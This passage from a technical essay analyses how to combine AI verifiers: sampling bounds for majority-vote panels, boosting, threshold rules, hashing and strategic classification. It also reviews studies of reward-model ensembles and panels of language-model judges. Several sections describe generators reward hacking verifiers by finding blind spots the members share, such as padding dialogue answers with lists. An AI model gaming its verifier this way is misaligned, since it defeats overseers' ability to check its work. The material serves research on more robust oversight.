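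The proof draws $k$ networks independently from the optimal mixture. The mixture catches any given wrong submission with probability at least $v$, the value of the game, so the share of sampled networks that catch it is an average of $k$ independent results with expected value at least $v$. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far such an average strays from its expectation, the probability that this share falls short of $v$ by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2k\varepsilon^2}$. The probability of such a shortfall on at least one of the $N$ submissions is at most the sum of the individual probabilities (the union bound), or $N e^{-2k\varepsilon^2}$. When $k$ exceeds $\ln(N)/(2\varepsilon^2)$, this bound is below 1, so at least one list of $k$ networks has no such shortfall on any submission.

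*On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms* proves that, for some games, the logarithmic bound on the number of strategies in a near-optimal mixture cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

A verifier that draws from the short list is still random. A majority vote removes the randomness, but it needs a stronger starting point. Suppose the mixture gives the right verdict on every one of $N$ inputs with probability at least $1/2 + g$. Setting $\varepsilon = g$ in the same argument shows that, if

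$$k > \frac{\ln N}{2g^2},$$

some panel of $k$ verifiers has a majority that is right on all $N$ inputs. In version A of the three-verifier example, the value is 2/3, so $g = 1/6$ and $1/(2g^2) = 18$. A million inputs then require $18 \times 13.82 = 248.7$, or 249 verifiers. The advantage $g$ affects the size of the panel much more than the number of inputs does.

| Mixture right on every input with probability at least | Panel for a million inputs | Panel for a billion inputs |
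|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 44 | 65 |
| 0.67 (version A) | 249 | 374 |
| 0.55 | 2,764 | 4,145 |
| 0.51 | 69,078 | 103,617 |

Such a panel does better than the value of the game. It catches a version A exploit every time, whereas a random draw catches it two times in three. This doesn't contradict von Neumann's theorem, because the value limits only mixtures of the original verifiers, and the panel is a larger verifier outside that set. Knowing every member of the panel doesn't help the prover, because the majority is right on every input.

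The argument shows that a good panel exists, but a randomly drawn panel may still be bad. With 249 verifiers and a million inputs, the bound still allows a 98% chance that a random panel fails on at least one input. Lowering this bound to $\delta$ takes $\ln(N/\delta)/(2g^2)$ verifiers, which is 332 for a 1% risk. In Version A, three independent draws produce one copy of each verifier only 2/9 of the time. Otherwise, some verifier holds at least two of the three votes, and the exploit it misses gets through. A developer with such a small population would put each verifier on the panel once, or weight the votes by the equilibrium probabilities. Sampling becomes useful when the population is too large to run in full.

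### Honest submissions and arbitrary text

The $N$ inputs have to include correct submissions, because a panel can also fail by rejecting good work. The value of a game in which the prover sends only wrong answers does not measure this kind of failure. For example, a mixture might catch every exploit with probability 2/3 but accept one unusual correct proof with probability only 0.4. If the verifier is redrawn for each submission, an honest prover who keeps resubmitting that proof will eventually succeed. A large fixed panel sampled from the same mixture will almost certainly reject the proof, however many times it is resubmitted. The mixture must therefore accept each correct submission, and reject each wrong one, with probability greater than one-half.

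If the prover may send any string of $L$ bits, then $N = 2^L$. The panel grows only with the logarithm of $N$, and so in proportion to $L$. Lipton and Young conclude that $1 + L\ln(2)/(2g^2)$ circuits are enough for a majority that is right on all $2^L$ strings.

That number is small for complexity theorists, who want to know whether a circuit of moderate size exists, but large for a developer. With $g = 1/6$, the bound requires about 12.5 verifiers per bit. A text of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 would need a panel of roughly 207,000 networks, all of which would have to process every submission. A much smaller panel might be enough in practice, because a network tends to treat similar texts alike and the union bound counts each text separately, but the theorem can't be used to calculate how much smaller.

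### Boosting as a game

A developer cannot easily check whether some mixture of classifiers is right more than half the time on every input. Boosting, a method of combining many mediocre classifiers into a good one, replaces this condition with one about training single networks. *Game Theory, On-Line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) derives boosting from an algorithm for playing repeated games. One player puts weights on the training examples and the other picks a classifier. Suppose that for any weights, some available classifier has a weighted accuracy of at least $1/2 + g$. By von Neumann's theorem, the same guarantee holds when the order of play is reversed, so a single mixture of classifiers is right on each example with probability at least $1/2 + g$. A weighted majority vote of that mixture is therefore right on every training example.

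Boosting resembles double oracle. Each round of boosting shifts weight towards the examples that the current classifiers get wrong, then trains a new classifier on the reweighted set. In double oracle, the new classifier corresponds to a verifier trained on honest submissions and against the prover's current mixture. The main difference is that boosting uses a fixed set of examples, whereas a prover keeps producing new ones.

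If boosting fails, the same theorem helps the prover. Lipton and Young show that if no circuit larger than size $s$ by a certain factor can solve a problem, then there is a short list of inputs that is hard for every circuit of size $s$. With one choice of constants, the list has $9s$ inputs and each of these circuits errs on at least a sixth of them. For a class of verifiers, the analogous list would be a small set of submissions that no single verifier handles well.

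Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, extended the game to image classifiers under attack. They maximize the margin, which is the share of the ensemble's weight that votes for the right label minus the largest share that votes for any wrong one, under the attacker's best alteration of the image. They prove that the maximum-margin ensemble withstands every permitted attack on the training set if and only if, for every distribution over attacked examples, some base classifier does slightly better than chance. They also prove that no other boosting method can give the same guarantee under a milder condition.

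Their experiment trained five ResNet-18 networks one after another, each on alterations designed to fool the ensemble, including the network being trained. Accuracy under a 20-step projected gradient attack rose from 51.92% with one network to 54.42% with five, and accuracy on unaltered images rose from 81.34% to 86.16%. Training five such networks jointly as one wide model gave 51.73% under attack, and a single deeper network with slightly more parameters gave 52.32%. Boosting therefore used the extra capacity better than ordinary training did. But the gain under attack was only 2.5 points, and accuracy remained far below the perfect score that the theorem guarantees on the training set when its condition holds. The deployed ensemble also averaged the networks' scores instead of counting votes, so the result is indirect evidence about majority voting.

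### A derandomization theorem with an average guarantee

The sampling argument above requires a correct majority on every input. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, prove a version that allows the mixture to do badly on some inputs. They replace a classifier that uses fresh randomness for each decision with a majority vote over $t$ random settings, which the developer draws once and keeps. Each setting is in effect one deterministic network.

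For a problem $x$ with correct label $y$, let $\varepsilon(x,y)$ be the highest error probability that the attacker can cause by choosing from a finite set $A(x)$ of altered inputs. Let $\eta$ be a safety margin between 0 and 1/2. If

$$t = \frac{100}{\eta^2}\,\log\frac{|A(x)|}{\delta},$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of settings, the fixed vote has an adversarial risk of at most

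$$\delta + \Pr\big[\varepsilon(x,y) \ge \tfrac12 - \eta\big].$$

The second term is the share of problems on which the randomized classifier is close to being wrong half the time. The vote may be wrong on all of these problems, but it is right on nearly all the others. In version A of the three-verifier example, with $\eta = 0.1$, the error probability of 1/3 is below the cut-off of 0.4, so the risk falls from 1/3 to at most $\delta$. In version B, the error probability is 2/3, so the bound does not limit the risk.

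A developer who knows only the average risk $\varepsilon$ must use the looser bound $2\varepsilon/(1-2\eta)$ for the second term. If a randomized verifier has an average risk of 10% and $\eta = 0.1$, the fixed vote could have a risk as high as 25% plus $\delta$. The theorem thus preserves robustness only up to a constant factor unless the errors are spread thinly over many problems. It also assumes that the attacker has finitely many options and that the settings are drawn independently, and the general set-up has two labels.

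The experiment in the same work does not meet these conditions. Ahmadi and colleagues started from a defence in which random, untrained filters make up three quarters of a network's first layer and change with every decision. They fixed 11 sets of filters, trained a separate network around each set and took a majority vote. On CIFAR-10, the vote reached 63.02% accuracy under a projected gradient attack, compared with 62.49% for a majority vote over 30 runs with fresh filters. On unaltered images, accuracy was 86.03% and 85.80%, respectively.

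Eleven networks are far fewer than the theorem requires. An attacker who can move each of an image's 3,072 colour values by up to eight steps in either direction has $17^{3072}$ options, for which the formula gives about 87 million settings at $\eta = 0.1$. The training also differed, since each network could adapt to its own filters, and that may account for the small gain. One result suggests that the attacks were too weak. Both systems scored higher under AutoAttack, a suite of attacks, than under the plain gradient attack (66.96% compared with 63.02% for the fixed vote), whereas in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, AutoAttack always reduced accuracy further than the plain attack. A count of votes gives an attacker no smooth gradient to follow, so an attack designed for majority votes might have done more damage.

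### When the vote makes things worse

In version B, where every exploit fools two of the three verifiers, a majority vote catches none of them, although a single verifier drawn at random would catch each with probability 1/3. Sampling a larger panel doesn't help. A random panel of three catches a given version B exploit with probability 0.26, and a panel of 11 with probability 0.12. For a version A exploit, the probabilities are 0.74 and 0.88. The majority vote pushes an exploit's acceptance rate towards 0 if it starts below one half, and towards 1 if it starts above.

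A majority vote can catch every exploit exactly when the value of the game is above 1/2, because this is the condition for some mixture to accept each exploit less than half the time. Changing the weights can't make a majority vote catch every exploit in version B. If one verifier had more than half the votes, the panel would catch the exploit that verifier detects but miss the other two. Correct answers still receive all three votes, so a threshold stricter than a simple majority could separate them from the exploits.

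A panel's average accuracy does not determine which case applies. Consider two populations in which every verifier is right on 80% of inputs. In the first, different verifiers fail on different inputs, so that 80% of them are right on any given input. The majority vote of a large enough panel is then right on every input. In the second, all the verifiers fail on the same 20% of inputs, and a panel of any size is wrong on exactly those inputs. A prover that finds such a shared blind spot can exploit it without limit.

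The sampling theorem does not apply here because it requires the mixture to be right more than half the time on the given input, and this mixture is not. Dependence between the draws is not the cause, since independent draws from a mixture always give independent verdicts on a fixed input. Adding more members from the same population does not help, because they have the same blind spot.

Dbouk and Shanbhag compared image classifiers under attack and found that a four-network ensemble with averaged outputs and a random draw from four networks both scored about 46%. This is consistent with the account above. If most attacked images had been like version A exploits, a fixed combination should have done much better than the random draw.

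### Reward models under optimization

Ensembles of reward models are a closer parallel to language-model verifiers, because training pushes a language model toward outputs that score highly, whether or not they are good. Two 2023 studies, both using models that are small by current standards, reached different conclusions about how much an ensemble helps.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, treated a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the ground truth and used it to label data for smaller reward models. They trained these in ensembles of five whose members differed only in random seed, which set the output layer's starting weights and the order of the data. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Using the lowest score works like requiring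 unanimity, since one member's low score is enough to fail a bad answer.

In one test, the researchers generated up to 12,500 answers per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. The ensembles improved the true score of the chosen answers over single reward models of 44 million parameters by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With the noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimization, in which the true score falls while the measured one keeps rising. Coste and colleagues did not observe this with the two more cautious rules. In reinforcement learning, those rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which substantially reduced performance.

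Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data to examine where the members' differences came from. They pretrained five language models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models for every task and model size. The models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time on the summarization and dialogue tasks.

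Ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining seeds were more robust than ensembles that shared one pretrained model. On a summarization task, outputs selected by a single reward model of the largest size beat the starting model's outputs 85.3% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed and 90% for one that varied the pretraining seed, with both ensembles averaging their members' scores. In reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues combined scores by mean, median and other rules. The median is the nearest equivalent of a majority vote, because the median of five scores exceeds a pass mark exactly when at least three of them do.

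Even the more diverse ensembles had shared blind spots, and training against them produced outputs that exploited these. About 8% of the answers in the dialogue data were lists. After training against the ensemble, the share was roughly 50%, and it was similar after training against any one of three of the five members alone. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source text. On another task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, presumably because fewer claims leave fewer chances for error. In each case, all the members scored the change as an improvement, so neither averaging their scores nor penalizing disagreement could reveal a problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree usefully near the boundary between good and bad outputs but extrapolate in the same wrong way far from their training data.

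The two studies may disagree partly because they measured success differently. Coste and colleagues scored outputs with the model that had produced the training labels. Eisenstein and colleagues found that an evaluator trained on the same preference data as the ensemble missed some reward hacking that a separately trained language model detected. They also inspected the outputs for specific faults, which a summary score can hide.

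A later experiment also casts doubt on how much separate members contribute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three separate reward models of 1.3 billion parameters with one model that had three output layers on a shared body. Under reinforcement learning, both reached a similar true score, and the shared-body model outperformed a conventional single reward model. So in that set-up, most of the benefit did not depend on separately learned representations. Output layers that share a body can hardly correct a blind spot in that body.

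### How many independent votes a panel of judges contains

Recent work on panels of language-model judges puts numbers on their shared errors. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation $\rho$, their average vote varies as much as that of

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.206 among ten open-weight judges, which makes them worth 3.51 independent ones. The same discount applies when all ten agree. By this formula, even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth fewer than five.

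*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an even lower figure, about 2.2 effective votes from nine judges. Adding judges beyond the fifth brought negligible benefit, and the effective number levelled off between 2.3 and 3.1, depending on the dataset. Reweighting the judges did not solve the problem, because the votes did not contain the missing information.

Changing only the training seed produced little variety here too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges that differed only in their seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 across different models. Developers who build a panel by repeating one training recipe should therefore expect more overlap in errors than these mixed panels show. Populations produced by double oracle might overlap less, since each new verifier trains on exploits that defeated the earlier ones, but none of these studies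 sampled a panel from an equilibrium mixture of language-model verifiers.

The effective number of votes also describes errors on ordinary evaluation items, so it does not measure exploitability. A panel equivalent to 3.5 independent judges on average can be no better than a single judge on the submissions that matter most, because a prover searches for submissions that a majority wrongly accepts rather than choosing at random among the panel's errors. The spread of lists in the dialogue experiment shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can find a pattern that a majority accepts without anyone designing an attack.

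## Turning the mixture's acceptance rate into one yes-or-no rule

The game gives no reason to set a vote's cut-off at one half. In version B of the three-verifier example, a majority vote catches no exploits, but requiring all three votes catches every one, because correct answers are the only submissions that pass all three verifiers. More generally, a threshold rule computes a submission's acceptance rate under the mixture and accepts the submission if that rate is above a fixed number $t$.

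Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' matching penny gap measures what a mixture gains over its members, but they also proved that if a mixture gives yes-or-no verdicts, some threshold on its acceptance rate yields a deterministic rule whose adversarial risk is no higher than the mixture's. Their proof is for classifiers under attack, and the argument carries over to verifier games under conditions that are easy to overlook.

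### Why some threshold is always good enough

Let $b$ be the share of submissions that are wrong. For each wrong submission, let $H$ be the highest acceptance rate the prover can reach with any of the versions open to it. For each correct submission, let $L$ be its acceptance rate, or the lowest rate to which an adversary can reduce it if the adversary may tamper with correct submissions too. The mixture errs when it accepts a wrong submission or rejects a correct one, so its adversarial risk is

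$$R_{\text{mix}} = b\,\mathbb{E}[H] + (1-b)\,\mathbb{E}[1-L].$$

The threshold rule accepts a wrong submission if $H > t$ and rejects a correct one if $L \le t$. Its risk is

$$R(t) = b\,\Pr[H > t] + (1-b)\,\Pr[L \le t].$$

Now draw $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1. A wrong submission gets through if $t$ falls below $H$, which happens with probability $H$. A correct submission fails if $t$ falls at or above $L$, which happens with probability $1-L$. These are the mixture's own error probabilities, so

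$$R_{\text{mix}} = \int_0^1 R(t)\,dt.$$

The thresholds can't all do worse than their average. At least one of them therefore has a risk no higher than the mixture's.

The theorem of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues has the same form. In general, they relate the mixture's risk to the average by an inequality ($\ge$), to cover cases in which the adversary can approach a highest rate without reaching it. The two are equal if the acceptance rate varies continuously or takes finitely many values. A mixture of $M$ networks has at most $2^M$ acceptance rates, one for each subset of networks that might accept, so equality holds for any finite population. If the networks have equal weights, there are only $M$ different rules, which require at least one vote, at least two votes, and so on up to $M$. The mixture's risk is then the simple average of the rules' risks.

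The three-verifier example confirms this.

| Votes required | Version A: exploits accepted | Version B: exploits accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | all | all | none |
| At least two | none | all | none |
| All three | none | none | none |
| Average of the three rules | 1/3 | 2/3 | none |
| One verifier drawn at random | 1/3 | 2/3 | none |

In version B, requiring unanimity raises the catch rate from 1/3 to 1. A threshold can catch every exploit without rejecting any correct answers whenever every correct answer has a higher acceptance rate than every exploit, even if the mixture accepts some exploits more than half the time. The threshold rule can therefore exceed the value of the game, as a majority panel can.

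Stricter thresholds hurt honest provers if the verifiers sometimes reject correct work. Suppose 20% of submissions in version B are wrong, and a tenth of the correct answers are each rejected by just one of the three verifiers. Those answers have an acceptance rate of 2/3, the same as the exploits. The mixture's risk is $0.2 \times 2/3 + 0.8 \times 0.1/3 = 0.16$. Requiring one or two votes to accept gives a risk of 0.20, and requiring all three gives 0.08. Requiring all three therefore halves the mixture's risk, but it raises the share of correct answers rejected from 3.3% to 10%, and resubmitting them doesn't help. The theorem limits the total error rate but not the separate rates for correct and wrong submissions.

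Under the threshold rule, unlike the random draw, the prover gains nothing by resubmitting the same exploit. The risk figures don't include this advantage.

The same argument applies to defences that add random noise to an input. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that, for any such defence, randomized smoothing with some threshold is at least as robust. Standard smoothing uses a majority vote, which fixes the threshold at one half.

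The theorem does not give the right threshold, so a developer has to estimate the risk of each candidate rule under attack. An attack designed for the random draw may be a poor test of a rule that counts votes.

### When the adversary sets the share of wrong submissions

The proof fixes $b$ before choosing a threshold, so it does not provide one threshold that works for every $b$. An adversary that sees the rule before deciding how many wrong submissions to send can therefore defeat it.

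Suppose that verifier $i$ rejects only exploit $i$ and honest item $i$, for $i = 1, 2, 3$. Exploit 1 and honest item 1 then receive identical votes, since verifier 1 rejects both and the other two accept both. A rule based only on the votes cannot separate them, even if it takes into account which verifier cast each vote. A deterministic rule that accepts this pattern of votes is wrong every time if the adversary sends only exploit 1, and one that rejects it is wrong every time on a stream of only honest item 1. Every deterministic rule based only on the votes therefore has a worst-case error of 1.

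The uniform mixture does better because it accepts each exploit with probability 2/3 and rejects each honest item with probability 1/3, so the adversary can raise its error to at most 2/3. A fair coin does better still, with an error of 1/2 on any stream. No rule based on the votes can improve on the coin, because accepting a vote pattern with probability $q$ gives an error of $q$ on the exploit and $1-q$ on the honest item, and one of these is at least 1/2.

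| Share of wrong submissions | Uniform mixture | Accept everything | Reject everything | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Worst share for that rule | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

For each fixed share, one of the two deterministic rules does at least as well as the mixture, as the theorem implies, so randomizing helps only when the adversary chooses the share.

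The damage depends on how much correct and wrong submissions overlap in acceptance rate. If some threshold accepts at most a fraction $\delta$ of wrong submissions under attack and rejects at most a fraction $\delta$ of correct ones, its total error is at most $\delta$ whatever the share is. In version B, unanimity makes no errors, so the share doesn't matter. A developer who can't predict the share should therefore choose the threshold that minimizes the larger of the two error rates.

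Randomness can also be necessary without an adversary if the measure of success is not a fixed weighted sum of the two kinds of error. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (Singh and Khim, 2021) gives an example with a single input that is sometimes positive and sometimes negative. The measure multiplies the frequency of true negatives by the frequency of true positives raised to a power $\theta$. Always giving the same answer scores 0 because it produces either no true negatives or no true positives. Answering "yes" with probability $\theta/(\theta+1)$ gives the best score, which is above 0.

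However, very little randomness is needed. Singh and Khim consider all performance measures that never fall when a classifier corrects a mistake. If such a measure has an optimal classifier, at least one optimal classifier outputs "yes" when the probability of a positive is above some cut-off, outputs "no" when it is below, and randomizes only at the cut-off.

### More than two outputs

When there are only two outputs, one number describes the mixture's behaviour on each input, and a single threshold on that number divides the inputs into accepted and rejected. With three or more outputs, the mixture has a separate probability for each label, and it can outperform every possible deterministic rule.

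*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with five equally likely points arranged in a ring, each with a different label. The adversary can move any two neighbouring points to a shared location, but never three to the same one. A deterministic classifier gives one label at each shared location, so it can protect at most one point of each neighbouring pair. Any three of the five points include a neighbouring pair, so the classifier can protect at most two points, and its risk is at least 3/5. A randomized classifier can give both labels probability 1/2 at every shared location. Each point then has an even chance of being labelled correctly wherever the adversary moves it, so the risk is 1/2.

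This is an instance of set packing, the problem of choosing items with the greatest total weight when some groups of items allow only one choice each. The items are the data points, with their probabilities $w_i$ as weights. A group $e$ is a set of points with different labels that the adversary can move to one location. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the classifier labels point $i$ correctly under attack. The labels' probabilities at any location sum to 1, so the best achievable accuracy is

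$$\max_q \sum_i w_i q_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i \in e} q_i \le 1 \text{ for every group } e.$$

A deterministic classifier must set every $q_i$ to 0 or 1, while a randomized classifier can use any value from 0 to 1, which gives the fractional version of the problem. In the ring, setting every $q_i$ to 1/2 satisfies all the constraints and gives an accuracy of 1/2. No fractional solution does better, because adding the five constraints counts every point twice and gives $2\sum_i q_i \le 5$.

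With two labels, conflicts occur only between points of different classes, so the graph of conflicts is bipartite. For bipartite graphs, the fractional problem always has an optimal solution in whole numbers, so randomizing gains nothing. The threshold theorem also gives this conclusion, since a threshold rounds the fractional solution to zeros and ones. If a wrong and a correct submission can take the same form, the threshold rule either accepts or rejects that form, so it protects at most one of them.

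A gap can also arise without a ring of five. In *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022) study three points of different classes, where the adversary can merge any two but not all three. If the points are equally likely, a deterministic classifier can protect only one of them, for a risk of 2/3, while a randomized classifier achieves 1/2. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues (2025) extend this to $K$ points. The deterministic risk becomes $1 - 1/K$ and the randomized risk stays at 1/2, so the gap is $1/2 - 1/K$. With ten classes, the risks are 0.9 and 0.5.

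This construction needs a separate class for every point. It also fails if the adversary's limit applies to each coordinate separately, because if the regions the adversary can reach from each point overlap in pairs, they then all share a common point. A second construction avoids both restrictions. It uses conflict graphs with no triangles but many odd cycles, and its gap also approaches 1/2.

More labels don't guarantee a gap. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example with four points and four labels in which the deterministic and randomized risks are both 1/2. They also show that, under standard assumptions, deciding whether a distribution has a gap of at least a given size is computationally intractable in the worst case. The constructions prove that large gaps exist, but they don't show how common these gaps are in real data.

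A verifier that answers "accept" or "reject" avoids this problem, as does a judge that picks the better of two answers. The problem remains for a verifier that picks the best of ten answers, assigns one of five grades, or can refer a case to a human as a third verdict.

### When the adversary's choices have a cost

The threshold proof assumes that the prover always uses the submission with the highest acceptance rate. That submission is the prover's best choice against the mixture, and no other submission does better against any threshold rule. If some submissions are harder to produce than others, the prover's best choice can change when a threshold replaces the mixture.

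Strategic classification studies settings in which people, such as applicants for a loan or a university place, know how the classifier works and can change their data at a cost. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give an example in which half the applicants have feature 1 and are unqualified, and the other half have feature 2 and are qualified. Moving from 1 to 2 costs 0.5, and being accepted is worth 1. If a deterministic classifier accepts only feature 2, all the unqualified applicants move and are accepted. Its accuracy is 0.5, the same as accepting or rejecting everyone.

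A random classifier can always accept feature 2 and accept feature 1 with probability 0.5. Moving would then raise an unqualified applicant's chance of acceptance by only 0.5, which is no more than the cost of moving, so nobody moves. The classifier is right about all the qualified applicants and half the unqualified ones, which gives an accuracy of 0.75. Both threshold rules derived from it have an accuracy of only 0.5, because a threshold below 0.5 accepts everyone and a higher one restores the full incentive to move.

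The loss from using a threshold is small if the costs of submissions are small. Suppose acceptance is worth 1 to the prover, no permitted submission costs more than $c$, and correct submissions stay as they are. Against the mixture, the prover never chooses a submission whose acceptance rate is more than $c$ below the highest available. Costs therefore reduce the mixture's risk by at most $bc$, and the best threshold rule is at most $bc$ worse than the mixture. In Braverman and Garg's example, $b$ and $c$ are both 0.5, so the limit is 0.25, which equals the difference in accuracy.

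The best random rule works quite differently in another of their examples. Three equal groups have features 1, 2 and 3, and only those with feature 1 are unqualified. Moving from 1 to 2 is free, while moving from either to 3 costs 0.9. A deterministic rule cannot separate the first two groups, so its accuracy is at most 2/3. A random rule can accept feature 3 always, feature 2 never and feature 1 with probability 0.1. Applicants with feature 2 then gain 1 by moving to 3, which is more than the cost, so they move. Applicants with feature 1 would gain only 0.9, so they stay, and the accuracy is about 0.97.

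These gains require commitment to the random rule. In the first example, once all the applicants have kept their true features, the classifier could switch to accepting only feature 2 and be right every time, but applicants who expected the switch would change their features. Braverman and Garg prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, any random rule that beats every deterministic one creates the same kind of incentive to switch. A developer who publishes a verifier and its random number generator may find it easier to keep this commitment than a university would. However, identical submissions would still receive different verdicts, which may be unacceptable or illegal in some settings.

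In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) give a theorem meant to apply to any family of classifiers. Under this theorem, randomizing helps if the best deterministic classifiers make some errors and two of them have no best responses in common. The proof assumes that the applicants' best response is also the one that harms the classifier most. This holds for unqualified applicants but not for qualified ones, whose success makes the classifier more accurate. If a qualified applicant needs a different change to satisfy each of two classifiers, choosing between the classifiers at random can make the applicant fail half the time. The theorem therefore needs an extra condition on how qualified applicants respond. Its result is also relative to the chosen family of classifiers, so it does not separate the effect of costs from the effect of a limited family.

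Pinot and colleagues also impose a penalty of this kind, on altering inputs, and prove that the game then has no equilibrium in pure strategies.

### When the available verifiers exclude the threshold rule

A threshold rule may be more complex than any of the verifiers it combines. The theorem compares the mixture with this new rule, not with the best original verifier, so mixing can still be worthwhile if the developer cannot build the rule.

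Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give a condition under which a single member of the original class is enough. If the union and intersection of the sets of inputs accepted by any two classifiers in the class are also accepted sets of classifiers in the class, then finite mixtures cannot achieve a lower risk than single classifiers from the class. This is because any threshold rule with positive weights can be built from unions and intersections. For example, with three equally weighted verifiers, requiring all three votes accepts the intersection of their accepted sets, and requiring two votes accepts the union of the three pairwise intersections. Unequal weights only change which combinations of verifiers are sufficient.

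Straight-line classifiers fail the condition because the intersection of two half-planes is usually a wedge. In the earlier four-point example of the matching penny gap, the best line has a risk of 1/3 and an even mixture of two lines has a risk of 1/4. Consider a rule that assigns point 1's class only if both lines do. Both lines classify point 1 correctly under attack. At each of points 2 and 3, one line is correct under any attack, and at point 4 the adversary can fool either line but not both at once, so the rule has a risk of 0. A rule that assigns the class if at least one line does has a risk of 1/2, because it fails at points 2, 3 and 4. The two risks average 1/4, as the theorem predicts, but neither rule is a straight-line classifier.

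This condition resolves an apparent conflict in the literature. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) prove that the game between an adversary and a two-label classifier has an equilibrium in pure strategies. Their classifier can use any region of the input space, the two classes occur in a fixed ratio, and the adversary can move each input freely within a fixed distance. All the conditions of the threshold theorem therefore hold, including closure under unions and intersections. Meunier and colleagues argue that randomization is necessary, but they study parameterized classifiers, such as neural networks, and a parameterized family may not include the threshold rule.

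Their motivating example has inputs at $-1$, 0 and 1. The input 0 has the label "no" and occurs half the time, while the other two have the label "yes" and occur a quarter of the time each. The adversary can move any input by up to 1. One classifier outputs "yes" below $-1/2$ and the other outputs "yes" above $1/2$. Each has an adversarial risk of 1, and an even mixture has a risk of 3/4. But a rule that outputs "yes" only when both classifiers do will always output "no", so its risk is 1/2. A single linear classifier with its boundary far to one side also outputs "no" on every input the adversary can reach. The example therefore shows that a mixture can beat its two members, but it doesn't show that a mixture can beat every linear classifier.

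| Work | Can randomizing reduce the risk? | Outputs | Cost to the adversary | Available decision regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pydi and Jog | No | two | none | any |
| Meunier and colleagues | Yes | two in the example | none | limited |
| García Trillos and colleagues | Yes | three or more | none | any |
| Braverman and Garg | Yes | two | positive | any |

All four works fix how often each class occurs, so none of them covers an adversary that sets the share of wrong submissions.

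### Conditions for language-model verifiers

None of these works tests a language-model verifier, but their conditions are easy to compare with how developers use one. A verifier that accepts or rejects each answer has only two outputs. During reinforcement learning, a developer may not need a threshold to turn the acceptance rate into a yes-or-no verdict. Using the rate itself as the generator's reward gives the same expected reward as drawing a verifier at random.

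The assumption about the share of wrong submissions is the least secure. That share may be stable when a verifier grades a fixed set of problems, but it changes during reinforcement learning as the generator improves or learns to exploit the verifier. Provers can also flood a public service with wrong answers. A threshold chosen when 10% of answers were wrong may then be far too lenient. Keeping both error rates low protects against these changes, but minimizing the total error on a test set does not.

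The computation and penalties involved in making a submission probably matter less. Finding an exploit can take a lot of computation, but reusing it takes almost none, so a prover that has a working exploit gains little by not using it. However, training methods that penalize a model for moving away from its starting point penalize some submissions more than others. Randomizing might then deter exploits that a threshold rule would reward, although the advantage is small if the penalty is small compared with the reward for acceptance.

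A developer can always construct the threshold rule for a finite population by running every verifier and adding up the weights of those that accept. This takes as much compute as a panel vote, and it does not show that one network of the original size could apply the same rule. A single language model that samples its reasoning has far too many possible runs to compute the acceptance rate exactly, so the developer has to estimate it from repeated samples. If those samples are new each time, submissions with rates close to the threshold will still receive different verdicts on different attempts.

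## Replacing random draws with a fixed pseudorandom rule

A verifier can give repeatable verdicts and still spread its decisions over the whole mixture if it computes its "random" choice from the submission itself. This is usually done with a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns any text into a random-looking number. In version A of the three-verifier example, the developer could divide the hash by three and use the remainder to pick the verifier. The same text would then always go to the same verifier, while a large batch of different texts would split almost evenly among the three.

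This rule runs only one network per decision but still requires storing the whole population. Like a panel, it is a pure strategy outside the original set of networks.

### What hashing preserves on average

Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, analysed a version in which the hash sets a threshold instead of picking a member. Let $f(x)$ be the acceptance rate of submission $x$, and let the hash $h$ give each submission a whole number from 1 to $k$. The rule accepts $x$ if

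$$f(x) \ge \frac{2h(x)-1}{2k}.$$

Each submission thus has its own threshold, and a submission with an acceptance rate of 1/3 passes for about a third of the possible hash values. This version needs the exact acceptance rate, so it has to run every member. The developer draws $h$ once from a pairwise independent family, in which the hash values for any two different submissions are uniform and independent.

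The aim is to match the mixture's averages, such as its overall rate of false acceptances, and not its behaviour on single inputs. For one such average and a large $k$, the rule differs from the mixture by less than

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{\delta}\sum_x P(x)^2\, f(x)\,(1-f(x))}$$

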